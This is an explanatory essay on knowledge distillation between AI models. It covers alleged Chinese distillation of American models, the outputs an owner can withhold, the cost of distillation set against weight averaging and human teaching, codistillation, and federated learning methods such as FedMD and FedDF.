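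Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. The US official could therefore be partly right. Researchers usually compare compute on a logarithmic scale, because each doubling tends to bring a similar improvement. On that scale, a fourfold saving covers log 4 / log 10, or 60%, of a tenfold gap. Distillation could then be the largest single factor in keeping up and still leave the student behind. However, Epoch AI estimated how much compute distillation could save, not how much any Chinese developer had saved with it.

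Developers who work with these methods tend to give distillation less credit. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues that text from a stronger model mostly gives a student a good starting point. The researcher attributes the large gains to reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, which requires varied tasks and reliable checks that are hard to build. DeepSeek showed that a model can learn to reason this way without examples from a teacher, although less efficiently. Zyphra also distils from other models, so the researcher has relevant experience but also an interest in the argument.

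Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, reaches a similar conclusion in *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. Xu thinks independent labs distil because China has no developed industry selling expert-written training data, and that losing access would set them back only until such an industry grew. He expected labs inside large technology companies to need distillation much less, because they have data from their parent companies' other businesses. Anthropic accused Alibaba soon afterwards. If the accusation is correct, the company with the highest count in the table is one that Xu expected to have little need for distillation. Alibaba may have distilled because it was cheap rather than because it had no alternative.

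Even complete records might not give a single figure for distillation's contribution, because distillation and reinforcement learning each increase the other's effect. Suppose a model scores 20 before either, 40 after distillation alone, 45 after reinforcement learning alone and 80 after both. Distillation adds 20 points to the original model but 35 to one already trained with reinforcement learning, so a developer could correctly report either figure.

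It is also hard to separate "homegrown" from "American" progress in Chinese models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list distillation as one of several American sources of Chinese capability, alongside smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the everyday use of American models in research. They think distillation deserves particular attention because its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively fixable. Model-written reasoning is now common on the public internet, so a developer can train on a rival's outputs without querying the rival's model, and even without meaning to.

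A student can also surpass its teacher at some skills. The White House wrote in April 2026 that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Imitation alone is unlikely to explain a skill at which the student outperforms its teacher.

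To measure distillation's contribution properly, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs. Only the Chinese developers could do that for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result. On present evidence, distillation probably made it substantially cheaper for them to keep up, but it hasn't been shown to be the main reason they caught up.

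### What an owner can withhold

Owners who sell access to a model can still decide how much of its output to reveal. Token probabilities are the easiest to withhold, because few ordinary customers need them. Withholding them rules out the standard soft-label and on-policy methods, which in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments transferred far more than text alone did. But R1's students got most of the way to its scores from text, so withholding probabilities won't reliably stop the transfer.

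A rival can also recover some of the missing feedback by asking the teacher to judge answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. A grade contains much less information than a probability for every token, but the teacher can grade the student's own work.

Reasoning traces, the long working a model produces before its answer, are probably more valuable to a rival than its answers alone. Models distilled from R1 learned from worked reasoning, while models trained on ChatGPT's short answers mostly picked up style. This suggests that showing only a brief summary and the answer withholds much of what teaches a student model to reason. The evidence is indirect, because neither experiment compared full traces with the summaries a company might sell. Anthropic and the US agencies report attempts to extract or reconstruct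 hidden reasoning, which suggests that the Chinese developers value it.

Hiding a model's reasoning protects it less when it works as an agent. A customer who uses a model to fix a program has to receive the changed code, and often sees each command along the way. The code and commands demonstrate how to do the job. Anthropic says that the largest of the three campaigns in its February report, run by MiniMax, concentrated on programming and tool use.

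Companies can also alter their models' outputs. The US agencies advise them to change responses subtly when they suspect distillation, and Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that would make outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Neither gives test results. Li, Cao and colleagues found that training on wrong final answers did their student little harm, so a few planted mistakes may do little damage to a student that is learning to reason. In maths and programming, the student's developer can also discard wrong answers automatically. Scrambling the order of the reasoning steps would do more damage, but customers would notice.

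Altered outputs should work better for facts and judgements that are hard to check, but there they would also do the most harm to a customer whom the owner wrongly suspected.

The most complete protection is to refuse access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, and Epoch AI points out that leading developers could keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers. Withholding only the newest model forces rivals to learn from an older one. Recent models seem to be worth more to them: when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But an owner that withholds its best model gives up the income from selling it.

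Requiring permission is a weaker barrier than restricting access, because a rival can break a contract. OpenAI prohibits using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic prohibits it without permission. Distillation itself is not illegal, and at the Chengdu talks US officials warned only that some of the activity could amount to intellectual-property theft.

### What would mutual pooling require?

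The transfers that US officials allege run one way, so they are not pooling in the full sense. A Chinese developer may combine skills from several American models, but those models learn nothing from the student. The teacher's owner does receive any information contained in the prompts. Caixin reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers passed their users' data to Claude in this way, which would be a leak of data rather than an exchange of capabilities.

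A rival can also distil only what the product on sale can do. If an American company's private agents learn from a year of work on its own research, a rival cannot distil what they learned until the company puts it into a model that outsiders can query.

Some knowledge also flows from Chinese developers to American ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download. Because these products start from the Chinese weights, they inherit what those models learned without distillation. Epoch AI adds that companies in both countries copy each other's published methods and hire each other's researchers. Rivals therefore already pool some of their knowledge through open weights and human researchers.

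Developers who wanted to pool their models' knowledge could distil much more effectively than a rival that sees only text. Each could give the others token probabilities, reasoning traces and access to a running teacher model that scores their students' text. The contested cases therefore don't show the limit of what distillation between companies could achieve.

Their arrangements would still be more complicated than averaging. If six developers each distilled their model directly into the other five, they would need 30 transfers. Distilling all six models into one shared student, and then that student back into each of the six, would take only 12. But suppose each stage recovers 60% of what is new, which is near the top of the range in the experiments with unrelated models. If the losses compound, only 36% (0.6 × 0.6) of one developer's new knowledge reaches another. The developers could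 avoid the second loss by all using copies of the shared student, but they would then give up their own models and whatever the student failed to learn from them.

Each developer would also have to share prompts that draw out what its models had learned. If those prompts came from an agent's work records, they could expose customers' secrets or the developer's plans. A teacher model can pass on faults as well as skills, so each developer would need a way to test what its student model had learned.

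The harder problem is giving developers a reason to take part. A developer far ahead of the others would give up its advantage for little in return, and what its models have learned privately may be, as Patel argues, its main protection against competition. Exchange makes more sense between companies of similar strength with different specialities, or companies that don't compete. Existing contracts could allow this, because Anthropic can already grant permission and OpenAI's terms allow exceptions. An agreement between American and Chinese developers would also have to overcome Anthropic's refusal to sell access in China and the US government's view of distillation as a threat to the country's technological lead.

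## How does distillation compare with weight sharing and human teaching in speed and cost?

Distillation takes far more computation than averaging the weights of identical copies, but it is thousands of times faster than teaching a person. By the estimates below, a model with a trillion weights can learn from a billion tokens of another model's text in about six hours on a thousand GPUs. A person would need almost six years just to read that text. The developer can also copy the trained student model without repeating the training, which isn't possible with a person.

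### Bits sent and bits learned

In a June 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton said that a sentence contains perhaps 100 bits and that people exchange about 10 bits a second. Two copies of a model can average a trillion weights. Hinton counted this as sending trillions of bits a second, which he said makes the copies "billions of times better than us at sharing information".

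The number of bits sent is a poor measure of what the receiver learns, partly because the size of a weight file depends on how precisely the developer stores each number. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) compared small models with 16-bit and 32-bit weights. A 32-bit model takes twice as many bits to send, but it stored only 9% more information (3.83 bits per weight instead of 3.51).

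They measured storage by training models on random strings, which a model can predict only by memorising them. For a string x, the amount memorised is

H(x) − log₂(1/p(x))

where H(x) is the information in the string and p(x) is the probability the trained model gives it. If the model gives a random 20-bit string a probability of 1/4, someone who has the model needs only 2 more bits to specify the string, so the model has memorised 18. As Morris and colleagues increased the number of strings, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

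Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per weight is lower, but it covers facts that a model can use to answer questions, which is closer to what people mean by knowledge. Reducing the trained weights to 8 bits each lost none of these facts, but reducing them to 4 bits cut the knowledge stored to 0.7 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits. A test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight, so the estimate depends heavily on the task and the training.

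If the estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per weight hold for much larger models than the researchers tested, a model with a trillion weights can store 2 to 3.6 trillion bits of information. At 16 bits each, the weights themselves take up 16 trillion bits. Sharing them therefore means sending between four and eight bits for every bit of information the model can store.

The other copies already know most of what the model knows. Suppose one copy has read a million tokens of company records since the last exchange. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, those records contain at most 17 million bits. The copy still sends 16 trillion bits, about a million times as many, because the size of the message depends on the size of the model, not on how much it has learned. The comparison is fairer to Hinton when thousands of copies each read something different, because one round of averaging then combines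 what they all learned.

The figure of 100 bits per sentence is also lower if we count only facts. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies takes six sentences to give a person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers drew these details at random from lists of known length, so we can calculate that they contain about 48 bits of information, excluding the name, or 8 bits per sentence.

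A model may also have to read a fact many times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits of knowledge per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit after 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they would have without the junk. With a special marker before the useful text, they stored half as much, and a developer could easily add such a marker to a student's lessons. These models started from random weights, and a student that already knows a language probably needs less repetition.

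### A billion tokens of lessons

The table compares ways of transferring knowledge from a teacher with a trillion weights. It assumes a connection that carries 100 billion bits a second and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so identifying one token takes about 17 bits. Sending only the teacher's 50 most likely tokens at each position takes 50 × 33 = 1,650 bits, because each token needs a 17-bit index and a 16-bit probability.

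| What the teacher's owner sends | Bits | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| A billion tokens of text | At most 17 billion | 0.2 seconds |
| 50 probabilities for each of those tokens | 1.65 trillion | 17 seconds |
| All 100,000 probabilities for each token | 1,600 trillion | 4.4 hours |
| The teacher's weights, at 16 bits each | 16 trillion | 2.7 minutes |

A full set of soft labels for a billion tokens takes up 100 times as many bits as the weights that produced them. But it can't contain 100 times as much knowledge, because the teacher computed every probability from its weights and the text. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and the student could have predicted many of them. That fits Yang and colleagues' earlier finding that keeping only the top 128 tokens lowered the student's score by less than 1%.

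At about 0.75 English words per token, a billion tokens is 750 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would take 5.7 years to read them without a break. At eight hours a day it would take 17 years, and the reader would forget most of it.

### The cost of teacher, student and checking

Sending the lessons is the cheap part of distillation. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training it takes about 6. For a trillion-weight teacher, a trillion-weight student and a billion tokens, this gives:

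- teacher's computation: 2 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²¹ operations
- student's training: 6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations

Distillation takes about 8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly four billion times the 2 × 10¹² needed to average two sets of a trillion weights. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per GPU, distillation would take about 5,600 GPU-hours, or 5.6 hours on 1,000 GPUs. Those 1,000 GPUs would be about 9,000 times as fast as a person reading without a break, and more GPUs would raise the ratio. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, so running and training them would take less computation.

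Copies have to keep averaging their weights to stay identical, so the total time is much longer than for a single exchange. A thousand exchanges of the weights in the table would take 44 hours over that one connection. Large data centres use many fast connections at once, but communication still limits this kind of training, whereas distillation is limited mainly by computation.

The developer may also need to discard much of the teacher's output. If the developer keeps one response in eight, as in the SimCT study, producing a billion usable tokens would take 16 × 10²¹ operations, more than twice as many as training the student on them.

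Checking answers is fast when a program can run the code or compare the result with a known solution. If people had to read every answer, checking a billion tokens would take the same six years as studying them. A developer would instead have to check a sample, or use another model as the judge and accept its mistakes. The developer would also need to test the finished student for lost skills.

Distillation isn't always worthwhile. If the developer still has the documents the teacher learned from, the student can train on them instead, which saves the teacher's 2 × 10²¹ operations. A teacher is more useful when the original data is private or lost, or when the teacher learned by trial and error. For example, an agent might fail a hundred times before it finds a good way to repair a program, and the student can learn from the successful repair without repeating the failed attempts.

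### Sharing predictions while models are still learning

Models can also learn from each other while they are all still training. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, call this codistillation. Hinton, the best-known advocate of weight averaging, helped develop this alternative to it.

In codistillation, each of N models trains partly on the data and partly on the others' predictions. For an input x with correct answer y, model i's loss is

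φ(y, Fᵢ(x)) + ψ(average of Fⱼ(x) over the other models, Fᵢ(x))

Here Fᵢ(x) is model i's prediction, φ penalises errors, and ψ penalises disagreement with the other models. The models train without ψ at first, because their early predictions aren't worth copying.

Anil and colleagues first trained a language model with the standard method, in which all the GPUs update one shared set of weights at every step. This worked well on 128 GPUs, but doubling the number to 256 brought no benefit. So they split the 256 GPUs into two groups of 128, each training its own model, and had the two models learn from each other's predictions, a method called codistillation. The two models reached the single model's best result in half as many steps and then beat it. On ImageNet, codistillation reached 75% accuracy after 5,250 steps instead of 7,250.

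In one test, codistillation helped only slightly when both groups trained on the same text, but much more when each had different text. So each model was passing on something about data that the other had not seen.

Each group computed the predictions with an old copy of the other's model. The copies could be 50 updates out of date without harming the result, though longer delays made it slightly worse. Weight updates become outdated much faster, because two models' internal units can take on different roles, as in the |x| networks, while an output such as the probability of "cat" keeps the same meaning in both. Codistillation can therefore work with far less frequent communication than ordinary shared training.

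In the worst case, computing another model's predictions adds nearly 50% to the computation in a training step. It didn't slow training in this experiment because the GPUs had spare capacity. Codistillation took 10,000 steps to reach about the same result as training two teachers first and then distilling them, which took 27,000. But all the models had the same architecture, and the groups sent each other complete sets of weights, which they used only to compute predictions.

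### Pooling between different designs

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phone owners train models together without handing over their data. The usual method averages the models' weights, so everyone has to use the same architecture. Researchers have also tested sharing predictions instead of weights between models with different architectures.

Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, removed that requirement. Ten participants each designed their own image classifier and trained it on public images, then on a small private set. They then repeated this cycle:

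1. Each model scores the same 5,000 public images, giving a number for every class.
2. A server averages the ten models' scores.
3. Each participant trains its model to match the averages.
4. Each participant trains again on its private images, so that its model doesn't forget them.

With ten public classes and six private ones, each participant sends 80,000 numbers per cycle, even if its model has a trillion weights. On average, the models' accuracy rose by 20% compared with working alone, and ended only a few percent below what they would have reached if everyone had shared their private data.

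In the hardest test, each participant had seen only one kind of animal or object from each broad group. A participant that had seen wolves but never lions, for example, had to recognise lions as large carnivores. It could learn this only from the other participants' scores on public images of other things, such as cats and trucks. This is closer to real pooling than most language-model experiments, because the participants had different knowledge and architectures. However, the networks were tiny, with three or four layers at most, and some participants had only three private images per class.

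Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, combined averaging with distillation in a method called FedDF. For participants with several architectures, the steps, as *Training Heterogeneous Client Models using Knowledge Distillation in Serverless Federated Learning* (2024) describes them, are:

1. Participants train on their own data and send their weights to a server.
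2. For each architecture, the server averages the weights of the models that use it.
3. The server runs all the participants' models on public images, which need no labels, and averages their outputs across architectures.
4. It trains each averaged model to match those outputs.
5. Participants receive the new model for their architecture and start again.

FedDF thus averages weights within each architecture and uses distillation to transfer knowledge between architectures. Lin and colleagues compared it with plain averaging on CIFAR-10. All 20 participants used the same small network, and 40% of them took part in each round. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach a target accuracy.

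| How the participants' data differed | Target | Plain averaging | FedDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately | 80% | 104 | 20 |
| Strongly | 75% | 325 | 39 |

These round counts varied a lot between runs, but FedDF needed far fewer rounds in every setting tested. Training longer between rounds helped FedDF but eventually made plain averaging worse, probably because the models drifted apart. So averaging isn't always the faster way to combine models, even when their architectures are identical. FedDF doesn't reduce the communication or computation in each round, because participants still send their weights and the server has to do extra training.

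Sharing too little information can also reduce quality. In an earlier method, participants shared only their average scores for each class, not scores for individual images. Lin and colleagues report that this reduced quality on MNIST by about 15% compared with averaging weights.

The survey *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) describes distillation as a standard choice when participants want to design their own models. *Feature Distillation is the Better Choice for Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) argues for matching features, the values a network computes internally. Features convey more than the network's final answers but are harder to compare between models with different designs.

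### Is distillation just teaching?

Hinton treats learning by imitation as a human handicap. A critic can therefore accept the previous sections and still argue that unrelated AI systems lose their special advantage over people, because they would learn from each other as human pupils learn from teachers.

One argument for distinguishing distillation from human teaching is the volume of text the student can process. In the worked example, the student got through six years of human reading in under six hours, roughly 9,000 times faster. That shows distillation is faster, but not that it is a different kind of process. The comparison also overstates the student's advantage, because a person can often learn a fact from one clear sentence, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of repetitions to store facts efficiently. The ratio for lessons learned is therefore likely to be well below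 9,000, although nobody has measured it.

Hinton gave a different reply in a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University in Canada. According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he said that a teacher model can provide 32,000 probabilities for the next token, while a human teacher gives one word. Even the small probabilities are informative. A model shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a higher probability than "carrot", so the student learns something about all three.

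No human teacher can provide soft labels for every word, so each example can teach more in distillation than in human teaching. But soft labels mainly reduce the number of examples needed, since enough sampled text would convey the same information. Rival companies can also withhold them, so this argument applies best to a developer that owns both models.

Scoring the student's own work is less distinctive, since a good piano teacher also listens to the pupil play and points out mistakes. The teacher model's advantage is mostly scale, because it can score every token of a million answers, which is more feedback than any pupil gets. But a human tutor can explain a mistake and show what to do instead, which the scores in ordinary on-policy distillation don't do.

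The clearest difference between AI systems and human pupils is that a trained model can be copied. A developer has to teach only one student model, whereas a medical school has to teach every new doctor, and the millionth costs about as much as the first. Spread over a million copies, the 5,600 GPU-hours in the example come to 20 GPU-seconds each, plus the time to copy a file.

In his lecture, Hinton compared weight sharing to a thousand students who each take one course and end up knowing all thousand. With distillation, one student would have to take all thousand courses, taught by the thousand specialists. That is much slower than averaging weights, but the trained student can then be copied any number of times.

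This answers the critic only in part, because distillation between two unrelated models is indeed a form of teaching. But people lack the second step, in which every model with the student's design gets the result with almost no extra work. The number of distillations depends on how many different models there are, not on how many copies are running. If six developers each run a million copies of their own model, the 12 transfers through a shared student counted earlier would update all six million copies, whereas six million people would each have to be taught separately.

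Copies of a model that synchronise their weights can share what they learn as they go, but distillation works in batches that take hours or days. If the developer replaces its running copies with the newly taught student, it loses whatever those copies learned in the meantime, unless it saved their records. Copying the student helps only those willing to use it, and a company that keeps its own model has to pay to teach that model separately.

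### Could a narrow channel be an advantage?

In a footnote to *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues in favour of discrete tokens and questions the assumption in all these comparisons that more bandwidth is better. He compares the token bottleneck to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them, which forces it to keep what matters most. He adds that leaders do something similar when they make people keep things simple.

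This could work for the accounts agent from earlier because its discovery about one supplier's prices fits in a sentence. Averaging would send 16 trillion bits, with the discovery spread invisibly among them. Any model that reads English can use the sentence at once, with no training. People can also read it and correct it if it's wrong, but only if the tokens form ordinary language, and Patel says they needn't.

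Some indirect evidence supports the idea. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they ran out of room, then relied more on general patterns. Although the limit was on storage rather than communication, the result shows that scarcity can push a network towards learning more useful patterns. Codistillation and FedMD also did well when models shared only predictions. Neither experiment tested written summaries, and the 15% loss from sharing only class averages shows that a channel can be too narrow.

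In his main text, Patel instead expects models to share internal representations directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Both views could be right for different kinds of knowledge. A sentence is enough to pass on the supplier's prices, but an agent that has learned to sense which approach to a proof is worth pursuing may be no better than a human expert at putting that into words. To teach that skill, it would have to supply thousands of worked examples or score the student's attempts, which would again require the time and compute of distillation.
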